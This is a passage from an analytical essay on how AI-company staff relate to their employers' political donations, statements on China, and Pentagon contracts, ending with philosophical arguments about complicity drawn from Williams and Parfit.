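But the statement left out that Lehane was one of several people who advised on creating the network. Transformer also reported that people in AI policy believed he had picked Josh Vlasto, one of the two operatives who run it, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the founders had consulted Lehane in 2025 and that he was not currently involved.

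A second difficulty came from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm. A month before OpenAI's statement, he told Transformer by text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that no group in its network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Vlasto and his partner, Zac Moffat, made every decision. Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president, but that would still mean that someone who spent the money thought of it as the company's. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its role. That accusation goes further than this evidence supports, because advising on a group's creation is different from funding or running it, and nobody has published a record of a payment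 by OpenAI.

Ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time".

By mid-July, seven OpenAI employees had personally given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that backs candidates who favour tighter safety rules. Its founders created it partly to counter Leading the Future. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who works on reducing AI's harms to society, gave $200,000 of the total. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that Cerón Uribe donated because he thought four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold private companies accountable. He called the decision "easy"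 because Guardrails was resisting Brockman and other technology billionaires who wanted to keep AI unregulated.

Cerón Uribe supplied over nine-tenths of the sum, so it is evidence of how strongly he felt but says little about how many colleagues agreed. It also did little to close the funding gap. By June 30, Guardrails had raised about $742,000, roughly a hundredth of what Leading the Future's main super PAC had taken in. Sneha Revanur, who heads the AI policy group Encode, thought the episode reflected somewhat well on OpenAI, because its staff evidently felt able to "flatly oppose the actions of their leaders".

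The New York Times made Brockman's Slack message public on September 30. Guardrails said pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed his mind. The message supports that, since he cited the distraction to staff. But the second payment was already late before the May meeting, and by then Leading the Future had become an embarrassment in Washington too. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, reports that about 100 Democratic campaign workers later urged their party to refuse the group's money. Staff pressure probably mattered, but it is hard to say how much.

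OpenAI's lobbying changed during the same months. It dropped the liability bill, backed a stronger Illinois bill, SB 315, and at the last moment backed independent audits in California. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), employees said they had helped push the company toward these positions. OpenAI attributed the changes to what it was seeing in its own technology, and other insiders said executives were also adapting to a hostile public. These changes affect the law more directly than withholding $25 million from a super PAC that still had $34 million in late October.

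### Immigration enforcement and the boycott

The gift to MAGA Inc. drew a different kind of anger. Five days after it became news, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officer killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and on January 24 federal agents killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. By January 26, more than 450 technology workers, including some from OpenAI and Google, had signed a letter asking their chief executives to call the White House, demand that ICE leave American cities and cancel contracts with the agency. The signatories argued that executives had influence, because they had persuaded Trump in October to call off a planned operation in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Tech workers urge CEOs to condemn ICE* (2026).

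Altman told staff that "what's happening with ICE is going too far", and Fortune (2026) reports that hundreds of them responded warmly. Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah publicly condemned Pretti's killing, which Dean called "absolutely shameful".

The argument about donations should also apply to Dean's post, yet few people would say the post implicated a Google engineer who supports ICE. If seniority alone makes an executive's politics the company's, it does so whether or not the person judging agrees with those politics. Treating Brockman's donation differently requires a further reason, such as what the money was for or who stood to gain.

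Some customers blamed OpenAI anyway. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT cited the donation and claimed by June that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). Some of them may not have cancelled, and 700,000 is less than a tenth of one per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users. But the boycott made the donation a practical problem for employees who had no part in it, because they own shares in the company and customers were refusing to use their work.

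### When a leader's gift becomes the company's

OpenAI separates private acts from company acts by whose money paid for them. This test is clear and easy to check, but it would let a company's leaders do personally anything the company preferred not to do in its own name. Four other questions help show when leaders have done this.

**Did the donation support something the company also wanted?** In 2025 Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal law to override state AI laws, a goal OpenAI shared. The overlap has since become harder to interpret. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after OpenAI did, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against the man who wrote it. OpenAI may have influenced the two groups, or all three may have noticed that voters had turned against them.

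Brockman's defence of his gift to MAGA Inc. makes the gift harder to see as private. He said he gave so that AI would benefit everyone, which is nearly word for word OpenAI's mission. MAGA Inc. has a much broader purpose than OpenAI, which should make the gift look more private. That view would be easier to defend if he had given because he liked Trump's tax policy.

The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* points out that OpenAI could benefit from the lighter regulation that the Trump administration promised. So could every other AI company, including those whose leaders opposed the gift. The possible benefit is a good reason to look more closely, but it doesn't settle whether the donation was Brockman's act or the company's. The gifts could also hurt OpenAI. Bruce Freed, who heads the nonprofit Center for Political Accountability, told Fearn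 that political contributions by top executives "can pose a serious risk to a company".

**Did the donor's title add weight?** Journalists often mention a donor's title whether or not the donor wants them to. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs as "backed by OpenAI", and the headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman says Trump will 'lead our country'* (2024) attributes a $1 million donation to Trump's inauguration to OpenAI, although the article itself calls it Altman's personal donation. It seems unfair to hold a headline against a donor. Recipients' beliefs are better evidence, because politicians who think the money came from OpenAI will treat OpenAI accordingly. That is why Leamer's messages matter, as does the advice from Lehane, who was in charge of OpenAI's relations with governments.

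**Did the staff create the wealth?** They largely did, though Brockman was also an early employee of the payments company Stripe, and outsiders can't tell which shares paid for which donation. This is the weakest of the four questions because it covers too much. If helping to create wealth made people partly responsible for how it is spent, OpenAI's engineers would share responsibility for Brockman's holidays. Brockman, who helped build the company that pays Cerón Uribe, would also share responsibility for the $200,000 that Cerón Uribe spent opposing him.

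The gift to Leading the Future comes close to an act of OpenAI, at least as things stood in 2025. The group's purposes overlapped with OpenAI's, a senior OpenAI executive helped at the start, and one operative counted OpenAI among his funders. The gift to MAGA Inc. looks more like Brockman's own, despite his explanation.

OpenAI's rule also protected its critics, and they should want to keep that protection, because a company that took responsibility for its president's donations would have a reason to vet everyone's. But a research engineer can't set OpenAI's policy, and nobody mistakes an engineer's donation for the company's position. Freed advises boards to weigh the reputational consequences when executives' private politics overlap with the business. A board could, for example, ask its most senior executives to get approval for donations to groups that lobby on AI, without vetting anyone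 else's donations.

### The same questions put to Anthropic

Anthropic's leaders have also spent money on politics, mostly to support AI regulation. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that reviewed federal filings up to June 2026, found that Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which belongs to the same network.

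| | Brockmans to MAGA Inc. | Brockmans to Leading the Future | Amodei to Public First | Anthropic to Public First Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $25 million | $25 million | $1 million | $20 million |
| Shared purpose | In part, by Brockman's account | Largely in 2025, less clearly since | Yes | Yes |
| Possible gain for the company | Lighter regulation | Lighter regulation | Rules it already favours | Rules it already favours |
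| Company's name or office | The press supplies it | An operative called OpenAI a funder | Amodei campaigns for similar rules as chief executive | Anthropic gave in its own name |
| Staff-created wealth | Probably | Probably | Probably | Includes investors' money |

By this test, Anthropic's staff are more closely connected to their employer's political spending than OpenAI's staff are to Brockman's. Anyone who says that Brockman's gifts implicate a researcher at OpenAI has to say, with more confidence, that Anthropic's spending on Public First implicates a researcher at Anthropic. They may still think that one cause is good and the other bad, but then they are objecting to the cause, and who donated matters little.

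Anthropic's cause also has a commercial motive, since the charge of regulatory capture applies to its donations as much as to its policy proposals. In its favour, Anthropic's employees could see what the company was funding and judge it for themselves, while OpenAI's employees had to ask for that information.

Mission Local describes workers and executives at Anthropic as "walking in lockstep". Five employees gave a combined $2.2 million to Public First, more than twice Amodei's own gift, and 45, under one per cent of the company's staff, gave $254,000 directly to Bores. The filings show that donors at Anthropic agreed with Amodei, but they don't show the views of employees who gave no money, including any who would have preferred the company to stay out of elections. Similarly, the $86,000 that 16 OpenAI employees gave Bores doesn't show what their colleagues thought.

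Researchers at Google DeepMind leaned the same way, though one software engineer, Kate Woolverton, gave $250,000 of the staff's total of at least $320,000. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that such employees are hard to replace and presumably feel secure in their jobs. Colleagues with less money or job security may hold different views, or may share these views but express them less openly.

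### Yao Shunyu's objection to Anthropic's statements on China

Yao Shunyu, a physicist who worked on Anthropic's Claude models, resigned partly because of the company's statements about China. Yao joined in October 2024, left on September 19, 2025, and started at Google DeepMind ten days later. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributes about 40% of the decision to strong disagreement with Anthropic's "anti-china statements", especially a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". The other 60% was more complicated and mostly involved internal information that Yao could not disclose. Yao also wanted experience of more than one company, and still recommended Anthropic as one of the best places for physicists to start in AI.

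Anthropic made the statements in its own name, so they were clearly the company's act. The case poses more of a problem for the second step of the argument, from the company to its staff. Yao believed that most people at Anthropic would disagree with the description of China, but still saw no way to stay. If Yao was right about those colleagues, an outsider who judged them by the announcement would have been wrong about most of them.

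Yao's complaint also shows why a company may not resolve such objections by changing its politics. Softer language about China might have kept Yao, but it could have troubled a colleague who fears what the Chinese government would do with advanced AI. Anthropic could avoid some of these conflicts by saying less about matters outside its business. But it would struggle to stay silent on China, because it has to decide whether to sell its models there and lobbies over which chips American companies may export.

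## The view that AI should not be sold for unrestricted military and police use

An AI developer that sells to an army or a police force has to decide what the buyer may do with its models. Since January 2026 the US government has pressed developers to allow any lawful use. Staff at Google and OpenAI have objected, and several have resigned. Some oppose all work for armed forces. Others would accept it with bans on mass surveillance and on weapons that choose and attack targets without human approval. Objectors at Google add that the company previously had such bans and removed them.

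### What Google and DeepMind promised

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the terms of sale specified that no DeepMind technology "will be used for military or intelligence purposes". In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner quotes this wording from Demis Hassabis, one of the founders who sold the company.

Google staff protested against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme. Their petition gathered roughly 4,000 signatures, and several employees resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Google gave up the work and in 2018 published AI Principles with a list of "AI applications we will not pursue". In *Why I'm Forced to Say Farewell*, René Mayrhofer (2026) quotes the list from his time as a director of security for Google's Android system.

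In the same year, DeepMind signed a public pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision. Many senior researchers also signed, including Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg, and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist.

| Promise | Who made it | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of sale, 2014 | Google, to DeepMind's founders | Any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology |
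| AI Principles, 2018 | Google | Weapons and other technology meant mainly to injure people; surveillance that violates international norms; technology whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights |
| Pledge, 2018 | DeepMind and individual signers | Taking part in, or supporting, the development, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons |

Using a model to plan an army's supply routes would break only the 2014 promise, while using one that picks human targets and fires on them by itself would break all three. The 2014 promise is the hardest to apply today because Google has since merged DeepMind with its in-house AI group, and people can disagree about which technology now comes "out of DeepMind".

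On February 4, 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". He later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles", and Turner argues that this cannot be true. Hassabis may have meant that Google's underlying values had not changed. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the current principles still call for human oversight, testing, and respect for international law and human rights. But managers have to interpret these general standards case by case, whereas the 2018 bans ruled out some uses in advance.

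### How "all lawful use" terms work

A developer normally attaches a usage policy to its model, listing what the customer agrees not to do. Under "all lawful use" terms, the customer may instead use the model for anything the law allows. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, whom the Trump administration calls its Secretary of War, instructed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Mowshowitz called such a demand highly unusual.

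These terms still forbid crimes, but they also permit anything lawmakers have not yet considered. For example, US agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers. Analysts once needed a lot of time to learn much from such data, but a model could combine the records into a profile of every adult in a city. A usage policy can forbid such profiling at once, whereas a lawful-use clause permits it until Congress or a court objects. The government is also the first to judge what is lawful, and outsiders can rarely challenge its judgment when the work is classified.

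### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic relied entirely on the contract to enforce these limits, because it had no technical means of doing so and could not see directly how the military used the model.

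In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei argued that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Both restrictions were narrower than many objectors would like. The surveillance restriction protected only Americans, and better models could remove the stated reason for the restriction on autonomous warfare.

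Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would let the government exclude its product from government systems on security grounds. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that the government would then have been treating the company as essential to national security, although the designation was meant for threats to it.

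Amodei replied on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On August 27, the California court set aside the first designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The court also found that a four-page memorandum contained the government's entire rationale. The government conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other "black box" model.

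The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. A 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that it applies even to a company with "noble intentions". Anthropic said it had no remote switch, but the judges answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions indefinitely. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI regulation.

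Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deceit and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

Both rulings can stand because the two laws define the risk differently. One designation is void and the other remains in force. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20.

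The dispute has made refusing unrestricted military use look much more expensive to other developers. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, far more than the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon agreement.

### What the three companies agreed to

OpenAI reached a deal for classified work on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and Google did the same two months later. The comparison below draws on the California court's findings, clauses OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and press reports of Google's contract by The Next Web, IBTimes UK and Tom's Hardware.

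| Subject | Anthropic's terms, which the Pentagon rejected | OpenAI's contract | Google's contract, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Anything outside a list of banned uses | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies | The system "should not be used for" mass surveillance |
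| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The system may not direct them by itself where law or policy requires human control | The system "should not be used for" them, or to select their targets, without appropriate human oversight |
| Domestic police work | No separate term known | Only as federal law allows | No term reported |
| Technical safeguards | Limited monitoring, with results Anthropic cannot see | OpenAI runs its own filters and keeps the model in the cloud | Google must help adjust filters and safety settings on request |
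| Company's say over operations | None | OpenAI may end the contract if the government breaks it | Google may not "control or veto" lawful decisions |

Google's limits are the weakest of the three. "Should not" can express either a hope or a duty, and the clause against vetoes makes it harder to argue that Google could enforce any limits. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI both claim the same red lines as Anthropic, and that critics consider the contract language behind them unenforceable. Google had apparently wanted stricter terms, since OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026), a summary of news coverage from earlier in April, reports that it was pushing for an outright ban on both uses.

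OpenAI's weapons clause adds little to "all lawful purposes", because it applies only where law or policy already requires human control. The company says a later change in policy would make no difference, since the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. But the only date in the published clause is in a sentence about testing, not the one about human control.

OpenAI's better protection is a technical restriction to cloud-only deployment. The company argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would have to carry the model on board. That is reasonable for a drone that must keep working after it loses its signal, but less convincing for a system that selects targets in a data centre and transmits them.

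OpenAI added its clearest language on surveillance on March 2, three days after making the deal. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that limiting the ban to "intentional" surveillance amounts to a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted OpenAI's statement that the contract excludes intelligence agencies such as the NSA. Carson co-founded Public First, a political group that Anthropic helps fund, so he is not a neutral critic.

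Control of the filters matters because the Pentagon has asked for fewer refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document that requested a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was a rejected draft. The Intercept obtained it through a lawsuit, along with other contract records totaling more than 400 pages. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the records include OpenAI's contract for classified networks, but that the government had not yet produced Google's equivalent.

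Anthropic's terms were the clearest, but OpenAI reasonably says that a usage policy is a weak safeguard by itself. Amodei has said he does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. A company that cannot see how a customer uses its model will not learn that the customer has crossed a red line unless someone tells it.

### Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

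Turner, who was a research scientist at DeepMind, has published the fullest account of an employee's attempt to change one of these contracts. Most of the people he describes have not given their side.

Turner began with immigration enforcement. After federal agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti, he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. Google says immigration agents only use services that anyone can buy. This did not answer his objection, which was to serving those agencies at all.

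Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject, so Turner looked for a few people the company could not easily replace. He settled on Dean, who had publicly condemned Pretti's killing and helped lead Google's work on its Gemini models. Dean suggested writing to Hassabis, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai, and Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian. None of the three replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch.

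Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic then gave Turner a more urgent cause. He tried and failed to get a statement from a professional body meeting in Paris. On February 26 he urged colleagues on an internal DeepMind channel to "stand strong with Anthropic", and more than 125 responded with a heart. He contacted supporters privately, and within a day or two about 250 staff had signed a petition asking Dean to resist an unrestricted deal. Turner later regretted that the petition asked for protection from surveillance only for Americans. In March, at Turner's request, Dean signed an amicus brief by Google and OpenAI staff in support of Anthropic.

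Several senior managers assured Turner that Google would never accept "all lawful use" terms. He thought it would, and used his holidays to write a 25-page framework that Google could offer the Pentagon instead. Its main mechanisms were these:

- The contract would bar targeting without human control and the profiling of people who were not specific suspects. It would allow uses such as missile defence.
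- Auditors would check compliance in ways that protected military secrets.
- A review body of seven, chosen by Google's chief scientist, would advise on contracts. Google Cloud, which sells them, would hold two seats, and members would sit out decisions on their own deals.
- The body could delay a deal by no more than ten days, and its advice would be private.
- If executives overruled it, a yearly report would tell all of Google's AI staff.
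- Executives could dissolve it only after giving notice and disclosing any breaches it had found that were still unresolved.

The review body could not have stopped a contract. Turner was relying on executives' reluctance to overrule it in front of their own researchers. He had watched Google drop its 2018 principles, and he wanted new safeguards that nobody could dismantle quietly. The design depended heavily on one person, the chief scientist, who at the time was Dean.

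Turner proposed to Dean over lunch on March 17 that Dean lead the body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. On April 1 Turner sent the framework directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. The senior staff never gave him an answer. Late at night on April 27, he learned from a group chat that Google had signed. He left on June 9 without a job at another AI company.

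Turner may be reading too much into other people's silence. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because a threat from someone so valuable would have won at least one binding clause. But threats can fail, and Dean may have pressed Pichai in private. By early August Dean had left Google too, and nothing public connects his departure to the contract. Turner also accepts that there may have been a legitimate reason nobody evaluated the framework, and that the Pentagon would have rejected it anyway. He wanted Google to offer it and give up the contract if the Pentagon refused, so the framework was a test of Google's willingness to lose the deal.

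Google has defended the deal without addressing the framework. Spokesperson Jenn Crider told reporters that the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" serving national security, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in a memo to staff that the company had worked with defence departments "since Google's earliest days". Value The Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* adds that Walker endorsed human oversight of weapons in the memo but did not specify the contract's safeguards. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its principles and gives employees ways to raise concerns.

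### The staff letter and the resignations

Just before the deal became public, more than 600 Google employees wrote to Pichai, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents who signed openly. They asked for more than Turner had, arguing that "the only way to guarantee" that Google avoided association with serious harm was to "reject any classified workloads". Turner signed, although he disagreed with where the letter set the limit. The employees' demand follows from the secrecy of the work, because nobody at Google can confirm that the military is respecting a limit on a network they can't see. But rejecting all classified work would also have ruled out missile defence.

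This petition failed within a day, although the 2018 one had succeeded. Google had more to lose by refusing than in 2018. Collins wrote in "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass" that Google accepted the terms to avoid Anthropic's fate. That is plausible, but Google has not given that reason.

Mayrhofer, who had signed the 2018 letter, announced his resignation in June. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026) reports that he told colleagues he was a pacifist who would not work for any military engaged in offensive warfare. He did not trust the word "lawful" because, he wrote, the current US government had repeatedly broken international law. He also complained that top managers had made the decision without internal debate. He stayed until the end of August to hand over his projects but immediately gave up any AI work that the contract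 might cover. Binding red lines would probably have kept Turner at Google longer, but they would not have met Mayrhofer's pacifist objection.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, made a narrower complaint when she resigned over its Pentagon deal. She accepted that AI has "an important role in national security" and expressed deep respect for Sam Altman. But she wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had "deserved more deliberation than they got". Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports her view that OpenAI announced the agreement before adequately defining its guardrails. OpenAI replied that the deal made its red lines clear. The amendment of March 2 gives her view some support, since OpenAI would not have needed to rewrite its surveillance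 terms within days if it had settled them beforehand.

Two more DeepMind researchers resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch, who had said in April that he felt "incredibly ashamed", told the BBC that Google's oversight was not sufficient for classified military work. Sofia Liguori had been on leave since the deal. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) traces her doubts to Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. She had joined in 2023 to help electricity grids run more efficiently, but came to think that general-purpose AI agents would do more harm than good in today's world, an objection that a better Pentagon contract would not have addressed.

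### The argument from broken promises

Turner also has an argument that people can accept whatever they think of military AI:

1. In 2018 Hassabis, Dean and others promised not to support lethal autonomous weapons.
2. In 2026 Google gave the Pentagon, which is seeking such weapons, access to its best models without a binding clause against that use.
3. People who stay at Google and keep improving those models are supporting whatever the Pentagon does with them.
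4. A signer in that position should therefore explain how staying fits the pledge, say openly that they no longer hold it, or leave.

The fourth step is reasonable. People make public pledges so that others can rely on them, and a signer who says nothing lets others keep relying on a promise that may no longer hold. Turner also allows signers to change their minds, so someone who now believes democracies need autonomous weapons can say so and stay.

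Signers are more likely to dispute the third step. Google's contract permits uses that the pledge forbids but does not require them, and researchers who improve Gemini are also improving it for schools and hospitals. Turner answers that Google chose to give up its control over the uses, and that people don't escape responsibility by arranging not to know. The pledge helps his case because it covers supporting such weapons as well as building them, but "support" is vague enough that a signer could dispute the step in good faith. In the announcement he co-wrote, Hassabis justified removing the bans by citing global competition and calling for companies and governments to work together on AI for national security. That explains why Google changed its policy, but not whether he still stands by the pledge.

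The argument applies directly to a small group. A researcher who joined DeepMind in late 2025 never signed anything and arrived after Google had removed its bans. Those who joined between 2018 and 2025 have a different grievance, because Google recruited them with principles it later withdrew. OpenAI also barred military use until it revised that policy, before it signed. Anthropic kept its word on weapons and surveillance under pressure, but in the same month it dropped its pledge to halt dangerous development.

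Turner also warns that if the signers do nothing when their employer crosses the clearest line they ever drew, governments and executives will expect them not to act on future promises either. He concludes that society cannot count on well-meaning people to stand firm, so it needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws.

### The case for selling to elected governments

OpenAI argues that the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems. Google made a similar point about global competition in its 2025 announcement. A democracy that fell far behind could lose a war, and its citizens could then lose the rights that the objectors want to protect. Armed forces will use AI whether or not careful companies supply it, and those companies' models may make fewer fatal mistakes.

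This is a good reason to work with the military, but a weaker one to do so without limits. The Pentagon used Claude for more than a year under Anthropic's restrictions and gave the company a Top Secret clearance during that time. The California court found that government customers had given Claude only positive feedback, apart from the dispute over the restrictions.

The democratic argument is harder to answer. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. The institute was the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei or Pichai. An executive who can veto killer robots could also veto the defence of an ally, which might appall people who welcomed the first veto. The institute adds that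 a supplier's power to withhold technology is dangerous even if the supplier means no harm, because an army may come to depend on a model that its maker later changes.

Amodei concedes much of this. He wrote that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. If a company declines to sell its product for a certain use, the government can still buy one elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic he had many other vendors. The democratic argument therefore supports the government's right to choose its suppliers much more than it supports punishing a company that turns down a contract.

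The argument also assumes that elected officials have decided what should be lawful. Axios reported in April that Congress had stalled on rules for military AI. Where no law addresses AI profiling or autonomous targeting, "all lawful use" leaves the choice to the executive branch. Turner told colleagues that the administration considered it lawful to kill more than 150 people off the coast of Venezuela, most of whom he believed were fishermen. A defender can answer that courts and elections exist to correct a government that misreads the law, but both work slowly, and a classified programme keeps from judges and voters the information they need.

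In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build swarms of drones that respond to voice commands, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware. This was a year after it deleted its ban on weapons, so its reviewers evidently still reject some military work. But they could judge that project because it had a stated purpose. They cannot tell from a contract for "any lawful government purpose" what the Pentagon will do with Gemini. Google could answer many of its critics by publishing the uses its reviewers considered before it signed, without revealing any military operation.

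Google's best excuse may be that it negotiated under threat. It had seen what happened to Anthropic, and a company that signs under that kind of pressure deserves less blame than one that signs freely. But the threat does not fully explain the terms Google accepted, because OpenAI had obtained firmer terms from the same government two months earlier and had asked the Pentagon to offer them to every developer.

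## Whether working for a compromised company makes a researcher complicit

Alex Turner accused researchers who keep improving Gemini of complicity when he argued that they support whatever the Pentagon does with it. Complicity means sharing responsibility for someone else's wrong by contributing to it. Many other objections rest on the same charge, but few of the accused staff made the decision in question, and most could not have stopped it. Philosophers disagree about how much blame such people deserve, partly because they disagree about whether a contribution has to make a difference.

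### George the chemist

In *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The chemist points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if he declines, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously.

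Utilitarians, who judge an act by how much happiness results from it, would tell George to take the job. Williams traces this advice to a doctrine he calls negative responsibility, that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On this view, if George refused the job, he would be responsible for the extra weapons the other chemist made.

Williams thinks the advice is wrong because it ignores George's integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and his deepest commitments. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons. He cannot remain committed to this if he treats it as one preference among many, to be dropped whenever other people's plans mean that dropping it would produce a better outcome.

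Integrity does not always outweigh consequences. In Williams's second case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim kills the other one. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot. He asks how much it matters that the captives are real and in front of Jim, when other people at risk may be hypothetical, in the future or far away. In that respect most AI researchers are closer to George, but one who expects a careless company to kill everyone within a decade may feel more like Jim.

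A utilitarian might call George squeamish. Williams answers that this charge assumes what it needs to prove, because it treats George's revulsion as merely an unpleasant feeling when George experiences it as a judgment that the work is wrong. *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, offers a better reply, which is that George should also ask whether his commitments are worth having. A researcher who believes that democracies need AI weapons could cite integrity as a reason to take the same job. Williams's argument therefore supports George's right to refuse, even if the outcome is somewhat worse, but it can't establish that the laboratory's work is wrong.

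### Small contributions to large harms

George would have been one of a few chemists, whereas thousands of people may work on a frontier model. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks whether people escape blame when their own contribution changes nothing. In his example, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference, so if only the effects of each single act counted, neither would have done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act that harms no one by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

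Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by too little to notice, but after a thousand presses all the victims are in agony. Parfit holds that each torturer acts wrongly, provided they know the combined effect of the presses and believe enough others will press. A researcher who reasonably expects no harm from a model does not meet that condition.

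Parfit also limits the guilty group to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This excludes a cook in the company canteen, since the others could have prevented the harm without the cook's help. The boundary is less clear when a company has more researchers than it needs, because several groups could then have prevented the harm. In such cases Parfit looks at what each person had reason to believe at the time.

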